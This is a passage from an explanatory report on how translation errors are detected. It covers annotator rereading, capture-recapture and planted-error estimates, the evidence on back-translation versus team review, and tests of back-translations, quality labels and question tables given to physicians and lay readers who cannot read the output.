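| The same annotator | 81 / 83 | 8 / 6 | 11 / 10 | 30 / 41 |
| Another annotator | 62 / 67 | 13 / 12 | 25 / 21 | 59 / 55 |
| Software | 48 / 48 | 23 / 28 | 29 / 25 | 174 / 202 |

Annotators who reviewed their own earlier marks without knowing it kept most of them but added 30 to 41 for every 100. Much of the disagreement between annotators may therefore come from missed errors more than from differences of opinion. Annotators added far more to the software's marks, partly because the software had found less. Annotators starting from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the two automatic systems. Those systems used models that are now old, so a current system might leave less to add.

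More marks are useful only if they are correct. Riley and colleagues had no answer key, so they checked whether separate groups of annotators agreed more after a second pass. When both sets of marks had been through a second pass, character F1 rose to between 0.36 and 0.39, and agreement on comparisons rose to about 57 percent for Chinese–English and 65 percent for English–German. People who mark more text will overlap more by chance, so the comparisons are the better evidence that many of the new marks were real errors. If an important text can be read twice, having a second person do the second reading adds more new marks than having the first person reread it.

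A second reader may also trust the first too much. To test this, Riley and colleagues took one document in each language pair and added false marks, labelled as major errors, to words that none of the three original annotators had marked. Annotators left an average of 13 percent of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25 percent in English–German. Most people left a smaller share than these averages, but one left 79 percent. An organization that has people check an AI system's error marks could add false marks in the same way to identify anyone who approves everything.

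### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many in the next catch are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, can also be used to estimate the number of errors in a text. Two reviewers check the same text without seeing each other's work. The first finds *A* errors, the second finds *B*, and *M* errors are on both lists.

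If the text has *N* errors, the first reviewer's detection rate is *A* ÷ *N*. Nobody knows *N*, but the second reviewer's list provides a sample of errors on which to test the first. The first reviewer found *M* of those *B* errors, a rate of *M* ÷ *B*. If the reviewers' chances of finding an error are independent, the two rates should be about equal:

*A* ÷ *N* ≈ *M* ÷ *B*, so *N* ≈ *A* × *B* ÷ *M*

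Together the reviewers found *A* + *B* − *M* different errors. Subtracting this from the estimate of *N* gives the number that both missed:

*Missed by both* ≈ (*A* − *M*) × (*B* − *M*) ÷ *M*

Suppose one reviewer finds 24 errors, another finds 20, and 16 errors are on both lists. The estimated total is 24 × 20 ÷ 16, or 30. Together the reviewers found 28 different errors, so about two remain. If only 14 errors were on both lists, about four would remain. The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small, and it can't be calculated when there is none.

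The method fails when both reviewers overlook the same hard errors. A translation might have 200 errors. Half are easy to spot, and each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding any one of them. The other half are fluent and plausible, and each reviewer has only a 10 percent chance of finding any one of them.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the text | 100 | 100 | 200 |
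| Found by each reviewer | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Found by both | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Missed by both | 1 | 81 | 82 |

The formula gives 100 × 100 ÷ 82, or about 122 errors, which would mean both reviewers missed only four. In fact, both missed 82. The reviewers seem reliable because 82 percent of the errors each one found were also found by the other, but each found only half of the 200 errors in the text.

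In general, if *a* and *b* are the reviewers' average detection rates, the method will tend to give:

*Estimated total* ≈ *N* × *ab* ÷ (*ab* + *c*)

Here *c* is the covariance between the reviewers' chances of finding each error. When the same errors are hard for both reviewers, *c* is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example, *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and *c* is 0.16, so the estimate is 200 × 0.25 ÷ 0.41, or 122.

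Revisers do share blind spots. Two translators from the group that overlooked *magistrado* would probably both have missed it, and shared misses like this make the formula's estimate too low. Pairing a lawyer with a linguist would help catch more kinds of error, but it could push the estimate too high, because two people who look for different things will find few of the same errors.

False alarms also raise the estimate. If two annotators each mark 100 errors and share only 32, the formula gives about 313 errors, with 145 missed by both. Many of the unshared marks may be matters of taste, so someone has to decide which ones are real errors before doing the calculation. The reviewers also have to work separately, so the second can't work from the first reviewer's marks. When the lists are independent and free of false alarms, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. An estimate of 20 remaining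 errors means the text needs more work, but if the estimate is two, there may still be many more.

### Planting known errors

Another way to measure a check is to put errors into the text on purpose and count how many the reviewer finds.

*Estimated total* = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

If the tester plants ten easy errors and ten hard ones in the 200-error translation, a reviewer would find about nine of the easy ones and one of the hard ones, which is half of the planted errors. The same reviewer finds 100 real errors, so the estimate is 100 ÷ 0.5, the correct total of 200. This estimate includes the hard errors that capture-recapture leaves out, and it needs only one reviewer.

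This method works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. If all 20 were easy, the reviewer would find 18, and the estimated total would fall to 111. Twenty planted errors are also too few for a precise estimate. If a reviewer finds 10 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 27 to 73 percent, which puts the total between 137 and 368.

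In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. They negated statements, reversed the meaning of adjectives, changed numbers and corrupted acronyms. Twenty-four professional translators then post-edited the texts in Italian or Dutch, some with doubtful words highlighted and others without.

The translators with highlights edited 16 to 20 percent more of the planted errors, but most of them said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Overall quality ratings differed little. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only three translators for each language and type of highlighting.

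A reversed number or a stray "not" is also a fairly obvious mistake, and a reviewer who catches every one may still accept "turned to" as a change of job. Errors that earlier reviewers missed, such as omissions that leave a smooth sentence, would make better test material. The tester should also include some odd but correct passages to measure the false alarm rate, and should not tell reviewers which texts are tests. The tester should keep a list of every planted error so that none reaches a reader.

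## Back-translation by a second translator

If nobody at a hospital reads Vietnamese, the staff have to rely on a reviser to tell them whether a translated consent form is correct. Back-translation gives them a second English text they can compare with the original themselves.

The psychologist Richard Brislin made the method popular with research at the University of Guam, where 94 bilingual students translated or back-translated short essays. The procedure that Brislin (1970) described in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* works like this:

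1. One translator translates the source.
2. A second translator, who has not seen the source, translates the result back.
3. Someone compares the back-translation with the source and lists the differences in meaning.
4. That person discusses the differences with the translators, and they correct the translation.
5. New translators repeat the process until the comparison turns up no more differences in meaning.

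The second translator must not see the source, because someone who has read it could reproduce it from memory.

*Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) describes Brislin's work in detail, although Coulthard, a medical translator, wants researchers to abandon back-translation. Brislin used the full procedure to translate a 33-item personality questionnaire into Chamorro, a language of Guam. It took six translators, three rounds and more than 200 hours. Brislin also reworded English items that had no close equivalent in Chamorro so that the two versions could match. A hospital could reword its own consent form in the same way, but the translator of a published medicine leaflet could not change the original text.

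Researchers now use back-translation mostly for health questionnaires and international surveys, whose questions must mean the same thing in every language for the answers to be comparable. Maneesriwongul and Dixon (2004), in *Instrument translation process*, reviewed 47 studies with translated questionnaires or tests and found that 38 had used back-translation. Tyupa (2011), in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*, says it is also used in international marketing and educational testing. Petkovic, Epstein and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Health Equity*, found 31 different guidelines for adapting questionnaires to other cultures. Most recommend a translation, a back-translation and then a committee review, but Petkovic and colleagues note that these recommendations lack empirical support.

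Back-translation appeals to people who are responsible for a text they cannot read, because it lets them review and approve a translation without knowing its language. In *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the Suffering Pictogram for Brazilian cancer patients* (2026), two translators who had not seen the original translated a Portuguese version back into English, and the original's author reviewed their work.

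### How errors disappear and false ones appear

People who compare a source with its back-translation never see the translation. Either translator may be responsible for a difference between the two texts, and the translation can still be wrong when they match. *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) gives three examples from Behr's research on a European survey.

| English source | Back-translation | Result |
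|---|---|---|
| "campaigning", as an example of what charities do | "election campaigning" | Real error found. The German was *Wahlkampf*, which means an election campaign. |
| "I have felt downhearted and depressed" | "I've felt low and depressed" | Error missed. The German was *depressiv*. |
| "a club, society or an association" | "an association, a collective or a federation" | False alarm. The translation was acceptable. |

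*Depressiv* usually describes someone with the illness, while *deprimiert* describes a low mood, but English uses "depressed" for both. The back-translator's "depressed" was correct, and most other translators would have written it too.

Back-translators can also repair a bad translation without meaning to. Suppose a German medicine leaflet says *Nehmen Sie höchstens zwei Tabletten täglich*, and the English translation reads "Take you at the most two tablets daily". Any competent back-translator would write the original German sentence, so someone comparing the two German texts would not see that the English was odd.

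Word-for-word translations do especially well in this kind of check. Here are two English versions of the leaflet's instruction *Bewahren Sie das Arzneimittel für Kinder unzugänglich auf*, each with a plausible back-translation:

| English version | Back-translation | Compared with the source |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep the medicine for children inaccessible." | *Bewahren Sie das Arzneimittel für Kinder unzugänglich auf.* | Identical |
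| "Keep this medicine out of the reach of children." | *Bewahren Sie dieses Arzneimittel außerhalb der Reichweite von Kindern auf.* | Different wording |

The version that English readers could take for an instruction about children's medicine produces a back-translation that matches the source perfectly. The good translation comes back with different wording, which a cautious reviewer might question. Translators who know that someone will back-translate their work therefore have a reason to stay close to the source wording, even where that makes the translation worse.

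According to Coulthard, Brislin's paper gives three possible reasons why a back-translation might match the original perfectly even when the translation is flawed. Both translators may follow the same habit, such as always pairing "friend" with the Spanish *amigo*, even though the words are not quite equivalent. The back-translator may work out the meaning of a poor translation. Or the translation may keep the grammar of the source, which makes it easy to translate back but useless to people who speak only the target language.

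### A simple model of the check

Three probabilities determine how well back-translation works:

- *r* is the chance that an error disappears on the way back.
- *n* is the chance that a correct sentence comes back with an apparent change of meaning.
- *k* is the chance that the comparer notices a difference between the source and the back-translation.

The comparer can catch an error only if it survives the second translation, so:

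*Detection rate* = (1 − *r*) × *k*

*False alarm rate* = *n* × *k*

These formulas leave out the rare sentence in which the back-translator repairs one error and introduces another. They apply to any round-trip check, including one that turns a computer program back into plain English.

Suppose that 50 sentences in a 1,000-sentence text contain a meaning error, and that *r* is 40 percent, *n* is 10 percent and *k* is 80 percent. These values are only illustrative.

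| | Differ after back-translation | Flagged by the comparer | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sentences with a meaning error | 30 | 24 | 26 |
| 950 correct sentences | 95 | 76 | 874 |

The comparer flags 100 sentences, 24 of which contain real errors, and misses 26 of the 50 errors. A more careful comparer would not help much. Someone who noticed every difference would catch 30 errors but also raise 95 false alarms, so the share of correct flags would stay at 24 percent. The other 20 errors would go undetected because the back-translation no longer contains them.

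Some projects pay for two back-translations. If the two translators work independently and the comparer checks each text separately, flagging a sentence when either back-translation differs from the original would catch about 36 of the 50 errors, with 146 false alarms. Flagging only sentences that differ in both would cut the false alarms to about six but catch only 12 errors. The gain from a second back-translation would be smaller in practice, because two translators often repair the same errors. For example, both would probably turn *depressiv* into "depressed".

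The instructions to the back-translator affect *r* and *n*, and specialists disagree about what those instructions should be. Brislin told students translating in either direction to convey the ideas and meanings without worrying about every word. That encourages a back-translator to write what the first translator must have meant. Behr and Hanke ask for a "documentary translation" with no improvements, so that faults in the first translation stay visible.

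A back-translator who copies faults should hide fewer errors, but will also make good, free translations look more different from the source. If copying faults halved *r* to 20 percent and doubled *n* to 20 percent, the comparer would catch 32 errors instead of 24 and raise 152 false alarms instead of 76. It would not help with "Keep the medicine for children inaccessible", because the most literal back-translation of that sentence is the original German. The back-translator would have to add a note that English readers could think the sentence is about children's medicine.

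### Whether different comparers find the same problems

Brislin's own results suggest that people who compare back-translations with originals are better at judging whole translations than at finding particular errors. Brislin and another rater separately compared 90 back-translated essays with the English originals. According to Coulthard, the numbers of errors they found in each essay correlated at between 0.71 and 0.93 for different kinds of essay. But only 51 to 64 percent of the errors on the longer of the two raters' lists were also on the shorter one.

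Brislin also had bilingual raters compare some of the translations directly with the source. Their error counts correlated at 0.58 with those from back-translation, so one count explains only about a third of the variation in the other.

In another test, Brislin asked people questions about the essays. The number of errors in an essay's back-translation correlated with the number of wrong answers from people who read the back-translation (0.76), but not from people who read the translation itself (−0.02). Most readers made few mistakes on either text, which made a correlation hard to detect, and Brislin suspected that the questions had been too easy. The lack of correlation for the translation would otherwise seem to count against back-translation, since the translation is the text that people will use.

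Brislin gave more weight to practical tests. Speakers of three Pacific languages followed instructions for making a paper picture, either in English or in their own language, and nobody made more than one of eight possible mistakes. Eighty bilingual students gave similar answers to the personality questionnaire whether they read it in English, in Chamorro or in a mixture of the two. Both translations had already passed the back-translation check. Brislin did not test one that had failed, so we can't tell whether back-translation was the reason these translations worked.

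Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, examined the method in a large professional project, the third European Quality of Life Survey. The survey covered 34 countries in 2011 and 2012. In GfK EU3C's *3rd European Quality of Life Survey Translation report*, the company that coordinated the fieldwork describes how it handled the translations:

- Two local translators worked separately on each new or changed question, and a local project manager settled on a final version.
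- An outside agency translated that version back into English. The coordinators hid and locked the columns with the original English, the two earlier translations and the comments.
- The coordinators compared the back-translation with the English and raised any problems with the local manager.

Behr first asked additional people to repeat the last step with the same texts. They were inconsistent in what they identified as flaws, so the result depended partly on who did the comparing. Behr then had native speakers check the translations themselves and compared their findings with those from the back-translation. Back-translation had found some real problems, but it had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems. Behr considers the missed problems more important than the false alarms. Checking a false alarm takes some time, but a question with an undetected error goes out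 to respondents.

Native speakers' judgments are an imperfect standard, since even professionals who mark translation errors often disagree. Some of Behr's hidden problems and false alarms may have been differences of opinion. The survey was also a hard test for back-translation, because two translators and a manager had probably already removed many of the obvious errors. But most organizations that pay for a back-translation also start with a competent translation, so Behr's results are more relevant to them than Brislin's. Brislin's translators in Guam were students, and Brislin excluded two sets of essays from part of the analysis because several were almost incomprehensible.

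### Experiments with and without back-translation

Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, tested what back-translation adds to the final text. The questionnaire, developed in Australia, has 40 statements about how people with chronic illnesses manage their health. Two translators each put it into French, and the team merged their work into one draft. Epstein (2013), in *Adaptation et validation d'un questionnaire de mesure d'impact de l'éducation thérapeutique*, explains how the team turned that draft into four versions:

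| Version | Back-translations | Who revised the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | None | Nobody |
| Back-translation only | Two | One person |
| Committee only | None | A committee |
| Both | Two | A different committee |

Each committee included one of the translators, a linguist, a patient, a clinician, a specialist in patient education and a member of the research team. Fifteen bilingual people compared the four versions with the English. Then 4,074 patients with arthritis, kidney failure or diabetes each answered one randomly chosen version.

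The bilingual assessors ranked the two committee versions highest (p = 0.0026). According to Petkovic and colleagues' summary, the versions made with back-translation were neither better nor worse than the others. A panel of eight people later voted on each item to choose a version for use in France. The committee version made without back-translation won outright on 18 items and tied for first on nine, while the committee version made with it won outright on seven and tied for first on 11.

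Each version had only one committee, so the second vote may reflect who was on the committees more than the effect of the back-translations. The vote is therefore weak evidence that back-translation made the text worse. But the experiment found no sign that it made the text better, and the current guidelines recommend the more expensive combination.

The patients' answers did not differ significantly between the versions, but this is weak evidence about meaning errors. The chosen French version omitted "often" from "I often feel angry when I think about my health". It also translated "I confidently give healthcare professionals the information they need" as *Je n'hésite pas à donner* ("I don't hesitate to give"), which the panel thought was more about trusting others than about confidence in oneself. Epstein reports that these items did not disturb the statistical structure of the questionnaire.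 Even a large sample of patients can therefore answer a mistranslated question without the statistics revealing the error, so the judgments of the 15 bilingual assessors are better evidence of whether the translation kept the meaning.

*Effects of Method of Translation of Patient-Reported Health Outcome Questionnaires* (Hagell, Hedin and colleagues, 2010) compared two Swedish versions of a 30-item questionnaire on living with rheumatoid arthritis. One team had used back-translation, while the other had used a panel of bilingual Swedes to translate the questionnaire together and then a panel of ordinary Swedish speakers to review the wording. Seven items were identical in both versions.

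McKenna, Hagell and colleagues (2009) report in *Evaluation of Alternative Methods of Translating Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* that 50 patients and two groups of lay people preferred the panels' wording (p < 0.0001), while 23 bilingual people had no significant preference. In a postal survey of 200 patients, the two versions were equally reliable, and their average scores differed by about one point out of 30, which was not significant.

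This study mainly shows that the panels wrote more natural Swedish, though people often cite it against back-translation. The patients saw only the Swedish, so they could not judge whether it matched the source. The study also compared whole procedures, so the lay panel may account for the better wording. Hagell and McKenna were not neutral either, since both had worked on *Adapting quality of life instruments* (Swaine-Verdier, Doward and colleagues, 2004), which argues for the two-panel method.

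### Translating and reviewing as a team

Many survey researchers now prefer a method called TRAPD, which stands for Translation, Review, Adjudication, Pretesting and Documentation. Researchers developed it for the European Social Survey. As Behr and Hanke describe it, the team works through these steps:

1. **Translation:** two translators work on the questionnaire separately. To save time, they can divide it between them.
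2. **Review:** the team meets to discuss the versions and reconcile them.
3. **Adjudication:** the team makes the final decisions.
4. **Pretesting:** the team tries out the questionnaire before the survey.
5. **Documentation:** the team records its decisions, the difficulties and who did the work.

The main difference from back-translation is that the team examines the translation in the target language. If one translator wrote *depressiv* and the other *deprimiert*, the team would have to discuss whether the question was about an illness or a mood. If both wrote *depressiv*, someone would have to question the word without a disagreement to prompt them. Team translation can therefore miss errors too, but they remain visible in the text the team reviews.

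Coulthard tried a similar approach with two experienced translators, who each put a questionnaire into Portuguese and then worked out a joint version. A back-translation of an early draft revealed no problems that the translators had not already discussed, and missed many that they had. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one questionnaire and Coulthard set out to show that back-translation was unnecessary. A second demonstration with a simpler procedure produced an unacceptable translation, which Coulthard blames on an inadequate translator.

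Coulthard thinks back-translation detects poor language skills rather than measuring the quality of a translation. The best argument for using it as a check is that it may help a client who cannot tell a good translator from a bad one, because a very bad translation is likely to come back with obvious errors. Once the translator is competent, the remaining errors are more often of the *depressiv* kind.

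More recent experience in Sweden also favours team review. *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire* (2021) describes the adaptation of a questionnaire about stigma towards people who apply for disability pensions, and reports that the expert committee, not the back-translation, identified the problems of meaning. This was a single project with no comparison group.

In July 2019, before they had any data, Behr and Hanke presented a design for a more direct test. They would have English survey questions translated into German and corrected through back-translation, then compare the results with existing German versions made by TRAPD teams. Two people would assess the errors and wording of each version without knowing which method had produced it, and a web survey would randomly assign respondents to one version or the other. Behr and Hanke expected TRAPD to do better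 where exact wording matters, as in personality questions, but to make little difference when experienced translators work on simple questions.

Teams cost more than a single back-translator and are harder to assemble for less common languages. Researchers at the meeting that Petkovic and colleagues describe worried that people would lack the resources to use committees.

### Back-translation as a record and a starting point for questions

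Son (2018), in *Back translation as a documentation tool*, accepts that back-translation is becoming obsolete for quality control but argues that it may still be useful as documentation. A researcher who wants to know why Korean respondents answered a question differently from Americans can read a back-translation to see roughly what the Koreans were asked. A back-translation used this way should be literal and include notes on words with no close English equivalent, and readers need not treat every difference from the original as an error.

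Translators can also use a back-translation to discuss the meaning with the person who wrote the source. In *Translation, cross-cultural adaption and measurement properties of the evidence-based practice profile*, a Norwegian team discussed the differences between the back-translation and the original with the questionnaire's copyright holder, and repeated the whole cycle three times before everyone was satisfied. The author of a question may know that "depressed" was meant to mean sad, while even an excellent translator might have to guess.

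There are more direct ways to get that information. The panel that chose the French health questionnaire had a sheet from the Australian developers explaining the purpose of every item, and could send them questions. A hospital could likewise tell the translator which parts of its consent form matter most and what each is meant to make clear.

If the hospital can afford only one more translator, a bilingual revision is probably a better use of the money than a back-translation. Both jobs need someone who reads English and Vietnamese well, but a reviser can see an error by comparing the Vietnamese with the English source, while a back-translator works without the source and may produce English that hides the error. Staff who also want an English version to read can ask the reviser to translate back a few critical sentences, such as those on the risks of the operation and the right to refuse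 it. If that English differs from the original, they should ask the reviser what the Vietnamese means before anyone changes the translation.

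## Aids for people who cannot read the output

Suppose a doctor in an American emergency department writes discharge instructions in English and translates them into Chinese with Google Translate. The doctor cannot read the translation, and the patient, who can, does not know what the doctor wrote. Finding a second translator takes time, and the patient is about to go home. Software can give the doctor some evidence about the translation within seconds, and researchers have tested several such tools on people in this position.

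### Four kinds of help

The simplest aid is machine back-translation, in which software replaces the second translator. It is free, and many translation apps reverse direction with one click. As with human back-translation, an error can disappear when the text is translated back. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on finding errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, cites early work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back perfect.

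A quality label gives the doctor a verdict instead of a text to compare. A quality estimation model scores the English and Chinese together, and the software turns the score into words. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, used a model whose scores run from −1 to 1 and divided them like this:

| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| Above 0.101 | The meaning is consistent with the source |
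| 0.072 to 0.101 | The translation retains most of the meaning |
| Below 0.072 | The translation preserves only some of the meaning and misses significant parts |

The score limits for each label were set using a bilingual physician's ratings of 125 sentences from simulated consultations. The middle band is so narrow that a change of 0.03 in the score can move a translation from the best label to the worst.

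Some models can also highlight the words they predict to be wrong, with a colour for each level of severity. The highlights are normally on the output, so a doctor who cannot read Chinese sees where a problem might be but not what it is.

The fourth aid is a table of questions and answers. Software writes questions about the source and answers each one twice, once from the source and once from the back-translated output. Different answers suggest an error.

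### Working through a question table

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, built a system that makes these tables in five steps:

1. A language model lists the separate facts in a source sentence, and a second model removes any that the sentence does not support.
2. A language model writes questions that the sentence answers, about three on average.
3. Google Translate turns the output back into the source language.
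4. The language model answers every question from the source, then again from the back-translation.
5. The reviewer, or a program, looks for answers that differ.

One of their examples is an English sentence about 7,162 COVID-19 patients, of whom 2,692 (37.6 percent) had an underlying health condition or risk factor and 4,470 (62.4 percent) had none. The researchers had a language model swap the two groups in the Spanish translation. The table shows the results, with the questions shortened.

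| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases are there? | 7,162 | 7162 |
| How many patients had a condition or risk factor? | 2,692 | 4470 |
| What percentage had one? | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| How many patients had none? | 4,470 | 2692 |
| What percentage had none? | 62.4% | 37.6% |

The faulty translation has all the right numbers, so someone skimming a back-translation for wrong figures might find nothing. But four of the five answers in the table clearly disagree.

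A program can also turn the table into a score by averaging the similarity of each pair of answers:

*AskQE score* = sum of the similarities ÷ number of questions

If identical answers count as 1, all others count as 0 and the program ignores commas, this translation scores 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. Another way to measure similarity is to count shared words:

*Word F1* = 2 × words in both answers ÷ total words in the two answers

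Word F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take at most two tablets a day, and the translation tells them to take at least two. The answers "at most two" and "at least two" share two words, so their word F1 is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. A correct translation that produced the answer "no more than two" would share only one word with "at most two" and score 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29. A person reading the answers would not make that mistake, which is a good reason to show reviewers the table as well as the score.

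Because all the questions come from the source, the table is poor at catching additions. If a translator adds "after breakfast" to the leaflet, a reader will see the addition in the table only if those words appear in the answer to one of the questions. In tests with planted errors, Ki and colleagues found an average word F1 of 0.81 both for additions that changed the meaning and for those that did not. Omissions averaged 0.75. Reversed meanings, as in the COVID-19 example, were much easier to detect, at 0.48.

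The table also can't reveal an error that disappears in back-translation. Ki and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether planted errors were still identifiable in the English. Across five target languages, about 10 percent of reversed meanings, 12 percent of harmful additions and 13 percent of omissions were no longer identifiable. In the simple model of back-translation, these percentages estimate *r*, the chance that an error disappears. They may be too low for natural errors, because a planted reversal is usually more blatant than a word like *depressiv*.

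The score was much less sensitive to errors that translation systems had actually made. In biomedical texts, word F1 averaged 0.74 for translations with only neutral marks and 0.69 for those with a critical error. When Ki and colleagues used the score to accept or reject these translations automatically, 75.8 percent of the decisions agreed with professional translators' error marks, compared with 68.9 percent for the best of the other automatic methods. But this was only slightly better than the 74.2 percent for a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed. The average sentence had only 3.4 questions, so that rule must have accepted nearly every translation.

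### Physicians and dangerous errors

Mehandru and colleagues tested back-translation and quality labels with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from six real emergency department discharge notes, each with a Chinese version from Google Translate. For every sentence, they decided whether to give the Chinese version to a patient who could read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They first did this without help. Then 35 judged the same sentences with a back-translation from Google Translate, and the other 30 with a quality label.

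Three bilingual physicians had found 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. The right decision was to give the patient an adequate translation and withhold an inadequate one. The main measure combined these decisions with confidence:

*Confidence-weighted accuracy* = (sum of confidence ÷ 5 for right decisions − sum of confidence ÷ 5 for wrong decisions) ÷ number of decisions

A correct decision with a confidence of 5 adds 1 to the total, and a wrong one subtracts 1. A wrong decision with a confidence of 1 subtracts only 0.2. As a percentage, the result can range from −100 to 100.

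The group with quality labels improved its score from 11.2 to 19.6 percent. The group with back-translations went from 7.9 to 8.6 percent, which was not a significant change. A physician who always chose a confidence of 3 would score 19.6 percent by being right about 66 percent of the time, and 8.6 percent by being right about 57 percent of the time.

Physicians who are right more than half the time can also raise their score on this measure just by reporting more confidence. If a physician always reports the same confidence *c* and is right in a share *a* of decisions, the score is (2*a* − 1) × *c* ÷ 5. For a physician who is right 66 percent of the time, moving from a confidence of 3 to 4 raises the score from about 19 to about 26 percent with no change in accuracy. The labels may therefore have improved the physicians' decisions, raised their confidence, or both.

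Back-translation was clearly better for the more dangerous errors. The bilingual physicians had also rated the clinical risk of each translation. The table shows the share of physicians who made the right decision on six of the riskier translations.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
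| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A fainting reaction | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| A painkiller that causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

Almost half of the physicians who had labels would have given a patient the faulty antibiotic instructions, compared with 6 percent of those who had back-translations. Much of this difference is due to the labels themselves.

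| Label | Adequate | Inadequate | Moderate risk or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent meaning | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Most of the meaning | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, only two had the worst label. Both high-risk translations, about the antibiotics and the knee, had the middle label. A physician told that a translation retains "most of the meaning" cannot tell whether the missing part is the dose. If physicians had withheld every translation without the best label, they would have stopped seven of the nine risky translations, but also five of the 15 adequate ones.

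Back-translation also had a drawback. Physicians who used it had lower confidence-weighted accuracy on the adequate translations than those who had quality labels. Lower confidence may explain some of the difference, but the result also fits a tendency to reject good translations because the back-translated English was poor. In one note, the patient was in the hospital because of "a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed". The back-translation was "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." The quality label for the same Chinese sentence was "consistent". Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so the second translation could easily have introduced the odd present tense, but a physician who knows no Chinese cannot tell whether it did.

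At the end, physicians rated their confidence in using the systems in clinical work. The average was 2.6 out of 5 in the label group and 1.6 in the back-translation group. The gap may have more to do with Google Translate than with back-translation, since the back-translation group had just seen more of Google Translate's mistakes.

### Sharing a translation with a neighbour

Ki, Duh and Carpuat, who developed AskQE, tested its question tables against other aids in *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025). They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing on COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. The participants judged whether each of 20 translations, half of them good and half bad, was safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer. They judged each one first without help, then with one of four aids: a back-translation, a question table, highlights on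 the Spanish, or a short written assessment by Llama 3 70B, a language model that newer ones have long overtaken.

Two definitions describe how the aid affected their decisions:

- *Over-reliance* is the share of decisions that changed from right to wrong after the person saw the aid.
- *Under-reliance* is the share that stayed wrong.

Together they account for all the wrong final decisions. The table gives results for the 72 participants in the final analysis, 18 with each aid.

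| Aid | Right without the aid | Right with the aid | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

People who used the question table had the highest final accuracy, but they were already more accurate than the other groups before they saw it. Back-translation improved accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and the question table by 10.6. The difference between their final scores was not significant, so the study does not show that the question table is worth the extra work of making it. Written explanations also improved accuracy significantly, but highlights did not.

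The explanations led people to change both wrong and right decisions. People with explanations corrected 51 percent of their initial mistakes, compared with 47 percent for back-translation and 55 percent for question tables. But they also abandoned 21 percent of their correct decisions, compared with 12 percent for each of the other two. People can follow a confident verdict without checking it, whereas they have to draw their own conclusion from two English texts or two columns of answers. Participants still rated the explanations as helpful as the back-translations and question tables, at 4.39 out of 5.

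"Under-reliance" does not quite fit all decisions that stayed wrong. If a back-translation hides an error, a person who still thinks the translation is safe has relied on the aid too much. The figures therefore combine people who ignored good evidence with people who had none.

All the aids left people with a serious problem on the bad translations:

| Aid | Good translations judged safe | Bad translations held for review |
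|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Question table | 84.8% | 68.7% |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Written explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% |

Without help, participants did no better than chance on bad translations. Even with question tables, they would have shared almost a third of the bad translations. Nine of the ten bad translations had planted errors that the researchers classed as critical. Six of those errors were reversals or other changes of meaning, the kinds that AskQE detects best. People might do worse with subtler errors.

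Half of the translations in this experiment were bad, which is far more than most users would encounter. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study of Google Translate in which 2 percent of Spanish sentences in discharge instructions carried a risk of clinically significant harm. If 20 sentences in 1,000 were bad and people judged them as they did in the neighbour experiment, people using question tables would hold back about 14 of the 20 bad sentences, along with 149 good ones. With back-translations, they would hold back about 12 bad sentences and 191 good ones. A bilingual reviewer could check the held-back sentences much faster than the whole text, but six to eight bad sentences would still get through.

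Highlights did badly partly because they marked words in the Spanish output, which participants could not read. One participant called them useless because they did not explain what the marked words meant. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested highlights on people who could read the output. Their 45 participants, most proficient in English, heard French recordings and read machine translations in English. They could give up points to have any sentence professionally retranslated so that a computer program could answer a question about the passage.

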